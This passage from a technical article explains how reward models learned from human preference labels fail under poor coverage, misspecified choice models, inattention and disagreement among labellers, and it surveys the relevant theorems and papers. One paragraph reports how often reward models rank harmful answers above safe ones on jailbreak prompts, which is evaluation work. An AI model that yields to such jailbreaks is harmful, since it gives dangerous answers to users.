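Suppose that people do label the odd context, but only once in 10,000 comparisons, and keep $\alpha=2$. Among 100,000 labels, about ten come from the odd context. Since $\sigma'(1)$ is about 0.197, and ignoring $\lambda$, the two standard errors are

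$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.197\times 99{,}990}}\approx0.007\ \text{(ordinary)},\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.197\times 10}}\approx0.71\ \text{(odd)}.$$

The true reward difference is 1 in both kinds of context, but the survey measures it very precisely in ordinary contexts and barely at all in odd ones. Although feature 1 matters in both, ordinary labels don't reduce the odd context's standard error here, because only odd labels carry information about feature 2. About 20 odd labels would reduce that standard error to half the true difference, and the recommendation would then be right about 98% of the time. Getting that many by random sampling would take about 200,000 comparisons.

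The bound can be very pessimistic when preferences are strong. At a reward difference of 9.2, $\sigma'$ is only 1/10,000, so by this measure each label adds almost no information. Yet one odd label was enough to correct the recommendation in the original example, because a greedy policy depends only on the sign of a reward difference, while the bound controls the error in its size. The same weakness affects the guarantee for the active algorithm of Das and colleagues, which contains the square root of the largest possible $1/\sigma'$. That square root is about 10,000 in their example, so the guarantee is uninformative at 100 labels, although an algorithm that sought out the odd context would do well there.

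Better estimation cannot fully remove the dependence on coverage. Let $\Lambda$ measure how poorly the labelled feature differences cover the average features of the best actions, and let $d$ be the number of features and $n$ the number of labels. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any method of learning a policy, there is a problem with coverage no worse than $\Lambda$ on which the learned policy falls short of the best one by an average of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. The result requires $d > 6$, $\Lambda \geq 2$ and a large enough $n$. Policies that avoid poorly covered actions can match that rate.

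These results also assume that the reward is linear in fixed features. For other reward models, Das and colleagues replace the length of $z$ with a measure of disagreement. They take all the preference functions in the model family that fit the existing labels about equally well, and find the largest difference between any two of their predictions for the comparison in question. If two networks fit the survey data equally well but predict different preferences for a rainy day, the data don't determine what to recommend on rainy days. Finding the largest difference between such networks is much harder than inverting a matrix when the networks are large.

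### The price of drawing contexts at random

Let $m$ be the probability that a randomly drawn context belongs to some set, such as rainy days or prompts about drug doses. It takes $1/m$ draws on average to get one label from the set, and the chance that all $n$ draws miss it is $(1-m)^n$, or about $e^{-mn}$.

| Probability of the set, $m$ | Average draws per label | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one label | Average draws for 20 labels |
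|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | about 300 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 3,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 30,000 | 200,000 |

For language models, it makes more sense to count sets of similar prompts than single prompts, because users seldom type exactly the same thing twice. Twenty labels on twenty different questions about drug doses can be as useful as twenty labels on one question if their feature differences point in similar directions. If the features don't capture what the questions have in common, each question may need its own labels.

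When developers draw labels from the same mix of contexts that users will meet, any set of contexts that the survey misses is usually rare for users too. A set with probability near $1/n$ makes the largest expected contribution to the average gap, and the survey misses it about 37% of the time. For 100 labels and a gap of 9.2, that contribution is only about 0.03. But many missed sets together could make the average gap large, even if each is rare. If all use were divided equally among 100 sets of contexts, each depending on its own feature, a survey of 100 random contexts would miss about 37 of them. In this example there are as many features as labels, so the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate does not guarantee a small gap.

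Developers who choose which prompts to label can avoid most of this cost. They may still have to search through $1/m$ prompts to find one from the set, but they only need to label the prompts they select, and searching logs is usually cheaper than paying people to compare responses.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, claims a harsher limit for contexts that are both rare and mislabelled, but the proofs do not support it. The working paper, last revised in September 2025, compares two possible worlds that differ only in which action is better on a share $m$ of contexts, where people favour one action by a small margin $\delta$. The abstract concludes that any algorithm needs exponentially many labels to tell the worlds apart. The proof shows that the gap is at least about $(\gamma/4)\,e^{-8m\delta^2n}$, where $\gamma$ is the loss from guessing the wrong world and $n$ is the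 number of labels, so this lower bound falls exponentially as labels accumulate. For $m=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$, it reaches a hundredth of $\gamma$ after about 4,000 labels. The proposed remedy, an oracle that flags the affected contexts, needs about 23,000 draws by the paper's count. Only about 230 of those contexts need a human label, but that saving comes from not labelling the other 99%, not from correcting bias. The calculation also requires the two worlds to produce different labels. They do in one statement of the problem, where people choose the worse action slightly more than half the time in both worlds. A learner who knew this could reverse the labels, but an ordinary maximum likelihood fit would treat them as accurate and favour the worse action. If the bias instead exactly cancelled the change in which action is better, both worlds would produce identical labels. The gap would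 then not shrink with more labels, and flagging the contexts would not help.

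## When the model of how people choose is wrong

In most of the examples so far, the commuters choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. Real choices can depart from the formula even when the features are adequate and the labels cover every context. Some departures only stretch or shrink the fitted rewards, which leaves the greedy policy unchanged, but others change the action that policy selects.

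### A wrong curve from rewards to choices

Suppose one survey answer in five is a careless click, equally likely to land on either option. The chance of preferring the first action is then

$$p^*=0.1+0.8\,\sigma(\theta^*\cdot z).$$

The better action still gets most of the labels, and its share grows with its advantage, but that share can't exceed 90%. Choices still depend on the advantage, as the model assumes, but the curve relating the two differs from the model's.

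The econometrician Paul Ruud, in 1983, and the statisticians Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan, in 1989, gave a condition under which such a fit still finds the right direction for the weights. Take any weights $b$, and look only at comparisons that share the same true reward difference $t=\theta^*\cdot z$. Among these, the average of $b\cdot z$ must be proportional to $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,b\cdot z\mid t\,]=c_b\,t.$$

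The condition holds when feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, or any other distribution whose contours are ellipses around zero. The label depends on $z$ only through $t$, and the log-loss is convex in $b\cdot z$, so replacing $b\cdot z$ by its average at each $t$ cannot raise the expected loss. For any weights $b$, the multiple $c_b\theta^*$ therefore fits at least as well, and the best fit is itself a multiple of $\theta^*$. The multiple is positive as long as the better action is always the more likely choice. Every fitted reward difference is then off by the same positive factor, so the greedy policy recommends the right action everywhere.

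A survey of a few contexts can easily break this condition. Suppose the travel app's makers collect labels on a short route on dry days and on a long route on rainy days. On the long route, the bicycle takes 50 minutes, all in the rain, and the bus takes 60 minutes, five of them in the rain. The true weights are still −1 for travel time and −2 for rain.

| Context | Feature difference (bicycle minus bus) | True reward difference | Answers for the bicycle | Fitted reward difference |
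|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, short route | (−1, 0) | +1 | 68.5% | +0.78 |
| Rainy, long route | (−1, 4.5) | −8 | 10.0% | −2.19 |
| Rainy, short route (no labels) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 31.5% | +0.12 |

With two labelled contexts and two weights, the fit matches both choice probabilities exactly. But careless clicks shrink a difference of 8 to 2.19 and a difference of 1 only to 0.78, so the fit treats rain as less important than travel time, when rain is actually twice as important. On the short route in the rain, the app therefore recommends the bicycle, with a gap of 1. More labels from the same two contexts do not remove that gap. The error comes from the model's curve rather than from coverage, since the two labelled feature differences span both features and a model with the right curve would recover the weights exactly.

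Labels from the short rainy route would help, even with the wrong curve. If each of the three contexts supplied a third of the labels, the fitted difference on that route would be −0.27 and the app would recommend the bus, though the weights would still be wrong. A survey restricted to close calls would also be safer, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range. When the true differences are small, careless clicks shrink all the fitted differences to about 0.8 times their true values.

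Some recent methods don't assume a formula for how people choose. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model directly on separate sets of preferred and non-preferred responses. The method still assumes that people would approve of the same share of the reference model's responses to every prompt.

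### How much a small error can matter

The careless clicks made the Bradley-Terry formula very wrong about the long rainy route. With the true weights, the formula gives the bicycle a 0.03% chance of being chosen, but 10% of the answers favoured it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a much smaller error can do as much harm. Their learner infers the reward from demonstrations, by watching what a person does. The labels are actions instead of comparisons, but the learner fits them by maximum likelihood in the same way.

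Their first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model of the person and any finite set of demonstrations. It shows that the person's true pattern of behaviour can be as close to the assumed model as one likes in KL divergence, and the squared error in the inferred reward parameters can still be more than half the largest possible. The error can be this large even though the divergence is small in every state and for every reward, and each demonstrated action is the one the person was most likely to take.

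In Hong and colleagues' construction, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter, also between 0 and 1, determines whether low or high actions are better. The learner sees one action, at 1, and infers a parameter near 1. The true parameter is near 0, but when it is, the person overvalues a tiny window of actions around 1 by a factor of a billion. Because the window can be arbitrarily narrow, this error hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, yet it accounts for the only action the learner saw. Hong and colleagues call this case adversarial and unlikely in practice, since the error has to sit exactly where the data fall.

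Their second theorem rules out such quirks by requiring the log-likelihood to curve downwards in the reward parameters by at least some constant $c$. With unlimited data, the bound follows from the way the log-loss splits into an unavoidable part and a divergence. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the fitted weights, $\tilde L$ the expected log-loss under the assumed model and $\tilde p_\theta$ that model's choice probabilities. Then

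$$\frac c2\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \tilde L(\theta^*)-\tilde L(\tilde\theta)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[D(p^*\,\|\,\tilde p_{\theta^*})\big].$$

The first step uses the curvature around the minimum. The second holds because the loss at the true weights equals the unavoidable part plus the divergence, and no weights can bring the loss below the unavoidable part. The squared error in the weights is therefore at most $2/c$ times the divergence. Because this bounds the squared error, cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the bound on the error itself.

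For comparisons, the constant $c$ depends on how well the data cover each feature. If a feature differs between the two actions in only one comparison in 10,000, and by one unit in that comparison, $c$ is at most 1/40,000, and the bound allows a squared error of up to 80,000 times the divergence. Even if the model of the commuters is nearly correct, the bound then guarantees very little about the weight on that feature.

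The experiments were more encouraging. In small grid worlds, simulated people headed for a goal or settled for a nearer, smaller reward, and the learner had to infer how much the goal was worth. Some of these people underestimated how often a move would go astray, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position, and its error fell steadily as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards their actual play.

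Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, so none could show a fit that trades one weight off against another, as the travel app's does. They also measured error in the reward parameters, which can change the recommendation or leave it the same, depending on the task. Hong and colleagues note that in some environments a small disagreement about rewards leads to a large loss.

### When people judge something other than the reward

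A smooth curve cannot help if people base their choices on a different quantity. In robotics and games, people often compare short clips of behaviour. The usual model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each clip's partial return, which is the sum of the rewards earned during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones. When actions have certain outcomes,

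$$\text{regret}=V^*(\text{start})-\big[\text{rewards in the clip}+V^*(\text{end})\big],$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that perfect play would earn from a given position.

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, for the two wasted steps and the two needed to undo them. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip, which seems much closer to how people would choose.

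Even when people do judge clips by partial return, their choices may not determine which action is best. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of earning $w$ or losing 10. If people always prefer the clip with the higher reward, they rank a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss, whether $w$ is 11 or 9. But the risky action is better than the safe one when $w$ is 11, since it earns 0.5 on average, and worse when $w$ is 9, since it earns −0.5. The two cases can't be distinguished from these labels, however many are collected. They could be if choices were noisy, because the size of each majority would give information about the size of the rewards.

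Comparisons between clips of equal length also leave the level of rewards undetermined, and noise does not resolve this second ambiguity. It is harmless in the travel app, but it can matter for a robot that chooses how many steps to take. If the fitted reward per step is +1 instead of −1, the robot maximizes its learned reward by avoiding the goal forever.

To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, with known costs for road surfaces and obstacles. After removing workers who did not understand the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out choices, the average log-loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model therefore predicted these people's choices better, though neither model predicted them closely.

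The effect on the learned policy depended on the number of labels. With training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, so the worse choice model did not cause a persistent gap on this task. But that result also depended on which clips people compared. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs purely to help the partial-return model, and without that batch, the partial-return model produced policies worse than random driving.

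The two models agree when both clips start in the same position, have outcomes that don't depend on chance, and end the task. A choice between two complete answers to one prompt meets these conditions if the conversation ends there. If it continues, people may also care about how an answer affects what comes next.

### Differences that people fail to notice

People can also intend to judge by the right quantity and miss the difference. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the log-odds of each choice are

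$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward difference people would see on careful reflection, $\beta$ is how much attention gets through to it, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the more familiar format. If $\beta$ is the same for every comparison and there are no defaults, the fit only rescales the rewards. The ranking can change when attention varies from pair to pair.

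The three-item example shows how. On reflection, responses A, B and C to one prompt are worth 2, 1 and 0. C has an obvious flaw next to B, but its faults are hard to spot next to A. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, so the better response wins 59.9%, 59.9% and 88.1% of the labels. Every majority is correct. If people compare the three pairs equally often, setting the derivative of the log-loss to zero makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. With the score of C fixed at zero, this gives

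$$\sigma(r_A-r_B)+\sigma(r_A)=0.599+0.599,\qquad \sigma(r_B-r_A)+\sigma(r_B)=0.401+0.881.$$

The fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, so the greedy policy recommends B, and the gap at this prompt is 1. A wins 59.9% of its comparisons, while B wins 64.1% because it easily beats C. More labels in the same proportions make this mistake more certain.

The outcome depends on the comparison graph, in which each response is a point and a line joins any two that people have compared.

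| Pairs that people compare | Fitted reward of A minus B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and A–C | +0.40 | A |
| All three, equally often | −0.12 | B |
| A–C and B–C | −1.60 | B |

In the last case nobody compares A with B directly, so their fitted order depends only on how each does against C. Adding A–B labels corrects the ranking once they make up about 42% of all labels, if the rest are split equally between the other two pairs.

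The same paper gives a test for this kind of error. Scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop in the graph. Here the loop from A to B to C and back gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no scores fit exactly. The test needs a loop, so it can't detect the error when only A–C and B–C are labelled. In that case the scores fit perfectly and the ranking is still wrong. A consistent default also passes the test. If people favour familiar formats by a fixed amount, the fit adds that amount to the reward, and the recommendation changes whenever the added amount outweighs the real difference.

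A 60–40 split may mean a small difference that people saw clearly or a large one that they mostly missed. The labels look the same either way, so a larger reward model would not solve the problem. With suitable defaults, the attention model can explain any set of choice probabilities with any rewards. Separating the two cases takes evidence other than the choices. In a laboratory task with 25 participants and 31,854 comparisons of tilted bars, a single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference. Response times gave more, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. The participants also differed sixfold in how strongly their choices followed the true difference.

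Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous language models, show some of the predicted inconsistency. Among 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. This difference is enough to reject, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that each model has a single score. However, the best-fitting scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, part of which was noise, and the evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes also mix many prompts and voters, so inattention may not be the cause of the inconsistency.

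### Labels from people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not given to the reward model. The most common example is the identity of the person who gave the label. If each person picks the option they like better, the probability that $a$ is chosen over $b$ is the share of people who prefer $a$, and a single reward function has to summarize the whole population's preferences.

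They prove that the summary follows an old voting rule, the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average share of the vote against the others. The proof assumes that every pair comes up equally often and that each option has its own unrestricted score $\hat u(a)$. It also adds a small penalty $\lambda$ on squared scores, so that a best fit always exists. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each option,

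$$\sum_b\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big)+\lambda\,\hat u(a)=\sum_b p^*(a,b).$$

The left side rises with $\hat u(a)$, so the option with more wins gets the higher score. This is also why B came first in the attention example.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot includes the information, while the other 20% each gain 10. Including it raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of the labels go against it, so the fitted reward favours leaving it out. The fitted reward fails to reflect a strong minority preference, as it did on the travel app's rainy days, but here the missing feature describes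 the person rather than the weather.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit can be wrong even when majorities agree with average utility. An example with ten commuters shows why. Five rank the bicycle first, then the bus, then the car. One ranks the bicycle first, then the car, then the bus. Four rank the bus first, then the car, then the bicycle. The six who rank the bicycle first get utilities of 3, 1 and 0 from their first, second and third choices, and the other four get 2, 1 and 0.

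| Option | Average utility | Votes against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 1.8 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Bus | 1.3 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| Car | 0.5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

The bicycle beats both the bus and the car and has the highest average utility, but the fitted model ranks the bus first. Choosing the bus loses an average of 0.5 in utility per commuter. If the survey had left out the car, the bicycle would have won. Commuters could also gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the first five claimed to prefer the car to the bus, the bus would drop to 11 votes and the bicycle would come first.

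Disagreement between people does not always change the recommendation. If each person's utility for an option is the option's average utility plus an independent random amount, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution for every option, the fitted order matches the order of average utility, and only the scale of the rewards is unreliable. In general, though, no method can recover the order of average utility from comparisons that reveal only which option each person prefers, even with unlimited labels for every pair.

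Labels can also disagree because the labellers were asked different questions. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, people chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%. The combined model judged helpfulness correctly 68.2% of the time, nearly as often as the helpfulness model, at 72.6%. These figures are consistent with a compromise between the two goals, but they cannot show that the combined model followed the Borda rule.

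How much utility pooling can lose depends on where the compared responses come from. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang give each user their own Bradley-Terry model and measure the loss by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the trained policy delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had. They showed that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$, which here is the number that multiplies utilities in the Bradley-Terry formula. When $\beta$ is large, people almost always pick the response they like better.

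Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between two distributions of responses, those that people compare and those produced by the reference model that the trained model must stay close to. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. Let $B$ bound the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If some response is 100 times as common in the comparisons as in the reference model's output, $B$ is at least 4.6. In a regime they call representative, the distortion is proportional to $\beta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, the distortion is at most proportional to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant.

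Developers can therefore avoid the worst of this loss without changing the choice model, by asking people to compare the reference model's own responses. The remaining factor of $\beta$ limits what pooled comparisons can guarantee. Distortion concerns only average utility, so a policy with low distortion could still serve a small group of users badly.

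## How large the lasting gap can be, and when a wrong model still chooses well

The misspecification level $\varepsilon$, the largest error that remains under the best-fitting weights, limits the size of a persistent gap. So does how well the labelled comparisons cover those that matter when the model is used. With poor coverage, a misfit too small to notice in the labels can produce a large gap. But some models still recommend the better of two actions every time, even though their errors exceed the margin between them.

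### How poor coverage magnifies a small misfit

The calculation is simplest if people report the reward difference itself, with some noise, and the developer fits the weights by least squares. Let $u$ be the true reward difference in a comparison with feature difference $z$, and let $\bar\theta$ be the weights whose largest error is smallest. Then

$$u=\bar\theta\cdot z+e,\qquad |e|\le\varepsilon.$$

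As labels accumulate, the least-squares weights converge to $\hat\theta=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[zu]$, where $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}_\rho[zz^\top]$ is an average over the comparison distribution $\rho$. Substituting for $u$ gives $\hat\theta-\bar\theta=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[ze]$. For a comparison that matters in use, with feature difference $v$, the misfit therefore shifts the estimate by

$$|v\cdot(\hat\theta-\bar\theta)|=\big|\mathbb{E}_\rho[e\,v^\top\Sigma^{-1}z]\big|\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_\rho\big|v^\top\Sigma^{-1}z\big|\ \le\ \varepsilon\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}=\varepsilon\,\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

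The first inequality holds because no misfit exceeds $\varepsilon$. The second holds because an average absolute value is never larger than the square root of the average squared value. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) use the same steps in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*.

This bound does not depend on the number of labels $n$, because $\Sigma$ is an average and more labels from the same distribution leave it unchanged. In the coverage bound for a correct model, the matrix was a sum over labels, so the length of a covered $v$ shrank as $n$ grew.

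As in the coverage bound, the gap can be no larger than the total error in the estimated difference between the best action and the recommended one, so

$$\text{gap}\le\varepsilon\,(1+\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}).$$

Suppose the travel app also chooses between two bus routes with equal journey times. Its only feature is how much less walking the first route involves, in units of ten minutes, and the best weight on that feature is 0.4. Commuters also care a little about crowding, which the app does not record. The first route is slightly more crowded than the second in the labelled contexts but slightly less crowded in the contexts where people use the app.

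| Contexts | Feature difference | Effect of walking | Effect of crowding | True reward difference | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 0.1 | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| In use | 1 | +0.40 | +0.05 | +0.45 | −0.10 |

The feature varies by only 0.1 in the labelled contexts, so $\Sigma=0.01$ and a feature difference of 1 has length $1/0.1=10$. The misfit of 0.05 makes the weight converge to −0.1 instead of 0.4, an error of 0.5. The app then recommends the second route, although the first is better by 0.45 and 61% of commuters would prefer it. The total error in the fitted difference is 0.55, the largest the bound allows.

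A few labels from the contexts in use would correct this. Each has far more influence on the weight than any other label, because its feature difference is ten times as large. In the limit of many labels, the weight is positive if there is more than one such label for every 450 others.

### The best choice of comparisons

Whatever comparisons a developer chooses, the average squared length of the labelled feature differences is exactly $d$, the number of features:

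$$\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z\big]=\mathrm{trace}\big(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\big)=d.$$

The largest squared length among all available comparisons is therefore at least $d$. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some distribution makes it exactly $d$. Under that distribution, every length is at most $\sqrt d$, and the gap at the worst context is at most $\varepsilon(1+\sqrt d)$.

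In the bus example, $d$ is 1, and the best design is to label only contexts where the walk differs by ten minutes. The weight then converges to 0.45, so the app chooses correctly in those contexts. It still chooses wrongly where the walk differs by one minute, but the gap there is only 0.01.

The guarantee is weaker with more features. With the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, a misfit of 0.05 allows a gap of up to 1.44, at which 81% of people would have preferred the other response. With the 12,288 features of GPT-3, the limit is 5.6. The gap reaches these limits only if the misfit has the least favourable sign in every labelled comparison. Misfits unrelated to the recorded features would largely cancel in a survey with many different comparisons, but misfits caused by something that changes along with a recorded feature, such as crowding, would not.

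The ideal design can spread over up to $d(d+1)/2$ distinct feature vectors, or about 295,000 for 768 features. Lattimore and colleagues point out that a much smaller set is nearly as good. With about $4d\log\log d$ vectors, roughly 5,800 here, the longest length is at most $\sqrt{2d}$. But finding such a set requires the features of every available option, so a language model has to generate the candidate responses first.

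### Low training error and high regret

In the bus example, the fitted weight has zero average error on the training labels and would have zero error on any number of noise-free new labels from the same contexts, yet the gap in use is 0.45. Lukas Fluri and colleagues make the general point in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that low average error in a learned reward does not ensure low regret, which is the true reward lost by acting on the learned one.

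Lattimore and colleagues explain why ordinary accuracy measures do not reveal the problem. If new cases come from the same distribution as the labels, the average squared error of least squares is of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$, so the number of features $d$ does not multiply the misfit $\varepsilon$. The factor $\sqrt d$ appears only in the error for the action the model predicts worst, which a greedy policy may well choose if the model overestimates its reward.

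*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that the same thing happens even when the labels include the contexts where the system is used. Suppose least squares must choose between two reward functions. The first is off by 0.05 everywhere, so its average squared error is 0.0025. The second is exactly right on 99% of the labels and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the other 1%, so its average is slightly below 0.0025. With unlimited labels, least squares picks the second. If people then use the system only in the contexts where the second function is wrong, its squared error is about 0.25, a hundred times that of the first.

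Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. If no context is more than $C$ times as common in use as among the labels, the squared error of least squares in use can approach $C\varepsilon^2$ and can exceed it by at most a constant factor. A similar limit applies to linear models. If a feature difference $v$ makes up a share $m$ of the labels, then $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\le1/\sqrt m$, so the amplification is at most 10 for a share of 1% and at most 100 for a share of one in 10,000.

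No single average error is low enough for every purpose. If the average squared error is $\eta$, the error in a comparison that makes up a share $m$ of the labels can be as large as $\sqrt{\eta/m}$. To guarantee an error below 0.1 in a comparison that makes up 1% of the labels, a developer needs $\eta$ below 0.0001. If the comparison makes up only one in 10,000 labels, $\eta$ must be below 0.000001. When the distribution of comparisons is fixed and includes everything that matters, a low enough average error guarantees good recommendations, but a misspecified model may be unable to reach it.

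This error is partly due to least squares, since a function with an error of only 0.05 everywhere was available. Least squares chose the second function because it was slightly better on 99% of the labels. Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which compares two functions only where their predictions differ by at least three times $\varepsilon$. In the example, that leaves only the 1% where the first function is clearly better. In the limit of many labels, the squared error of their method is of order $\varepsilon^2$, whatever the value of $C$. The method needs at least some labels from every context in use, so it could not have helped in the bus example. It also searches over pairs of functions, which would probably take a lot of computation for large networks.

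### Worst cases for learners that see rewards

Most of the theory on misspecified linear rewards concerns bandit problems. In each of $n$ rounds, a learner picks an action and sees its numerical reward, usually with noise. The learner's regret is the sum of its suboptimality gaps over the rounds. If regret grows in proportion to $n$, the average gap per round does not approach zero.

Lattimore and colleagues, adapting an argument by Simon Du and colleagues, show how hard it can be to find an action whose gap is close to $\varepsilon$. In a space with many dimensions, one can place an enormous number of unit vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other. Let these be the features of the actions. One action, with features $a^*$, has reward $\delta$, and all the others have reward 0. The weights $\delta a^*$ predict the best reward exactly and every other reward to within $\varepsilon$,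 provided that no two vectors have an inner product larger than $\varepsilon/\delta$. The linear model is therefore nearly right. But every action except the best returns the same reward of 0, so the learner gets no hint of where to look and must try about half of them on average. The number of trials can be at least

$$\tfrac12\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{d-1}{8}\big(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\big)^2\Big).$$

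With 768 features, getting the gap below $2\varepsilon$ may take about 13 billion trials. For a gap below $10\varepsilon$, the formula gives a minimum of about one trial, which is no real constraint. The guarantee for the small near-optimal design starts at a gap of about $80\varepsilon$, and the results don't settle what happens between $10\varepsilon$ and $80\varepsilon$.

For learning over many rounds, Lattimore and colleagues give a method that repeatedly tests a well-chosen set of actions and drops those that look clearly worse. Its regret is at most of order

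$$\sqrt{dn\log(nk)}+\varepsilon n\sqrt d\,\log n,$$

where $k$ is the number of actions. The first term would be there even if the model were correct, and its contribution per round fades. The second leaves a gap of about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round, apart from the logarithm. These results are for a single fixed set of actions, but Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026), in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, note that problems with independently drawn contexts can be reduced to that case. They extend the reduction to contexts that depend on earlier ones, and treat the resulting bias as a small misfit.

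Their lower bound says that, on some problem, regret is at least

$$\varepsilon\,\min\!\Big(n,\tfrac{k-1}{2}\Big)\sqrt{\tfrac{d-1}{8\log k}}.$$

If the number of actions is fixed, this bound stops growing once $n$ passes $(k-1)/2$. A learner with enough rounds can ignore the features, try every action and keep the best. The bound therefore does not by itself show that a gap persists, and neither does the odd-context example from Das and colleagues.

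*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) had already shown that relying on a linear model can lead to large regret when the model is wrong. Suppose a method's regret is of the best possible order, $d\sqrt n$, whenever rewards are exactly linear. On a linear problem with about $\sqrt n$ actions, the method can make only about $\sqrt n$ bad choices in total, so it must try some inferior action only a few times. If we change the problem by raising that action's reward until it is the best, the method will probably still try it only a few times, and its regret will grow in proportion to $n$. This argument, too, requires the number of actions to grow with the number of rounds.

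Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing for linearity first. Their learner uses $d$ actions to predict the reward of another and abandons the features if the prediction is far off. This works when nearly every action deviates from the linear model. If only one action deviates, the test usually misses it, because the learner is unlikely to sample that action.

An appendix by Lattimore and colleagues describes a failure that is much closer to the bus example and needs only two features. For the first half of the rounds, the learner sees actions with tiny features, $(\varepsilon,0)$ in odd rounds and $(0,\varepsilon)$ in even ones. The best weights are $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, but a misfit of size $\varepsilon$ reverses the sign of both rewards, so the fitted weights approach $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. In the second half, the learner chooses between an action with features $(2,1)$, whose true reward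 is ½, and one with features $(0,0)$ and reward 0. It estimates the first action's reward as −½, so it picks the second every time. However small $\varepsilon$ is, the total regret over $n$ rounds is about $n/4$ (the appendix has $n/2$, which seems to be a slip).

The learner in this example is LinUCB, a standard algorithm that picks the action with the highest plausible reward. Lattimore and colleagues repair it by widening the range of plausible rewards to allow for the misfit, but the learner then has to know $\varepsilon$. Foster, Gentile and colleagues removed that requirement in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) by running several versions of an algorithm and learning which to rely on. The regret of their method is of order $d\sqrt n+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,n$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they call the second term the "price of misspecification".

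Their $\varepsilon$ is also easier to keep small because it is the root-mean-square, over rounds, of the largest misfit in each round, rather than the largest misfit anywhere. If the model is off by 1 in one context out of 10,000 and correct in the rest, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. However, the guarantee covers the average gap over rounds, so it provides little information about the one bad context.

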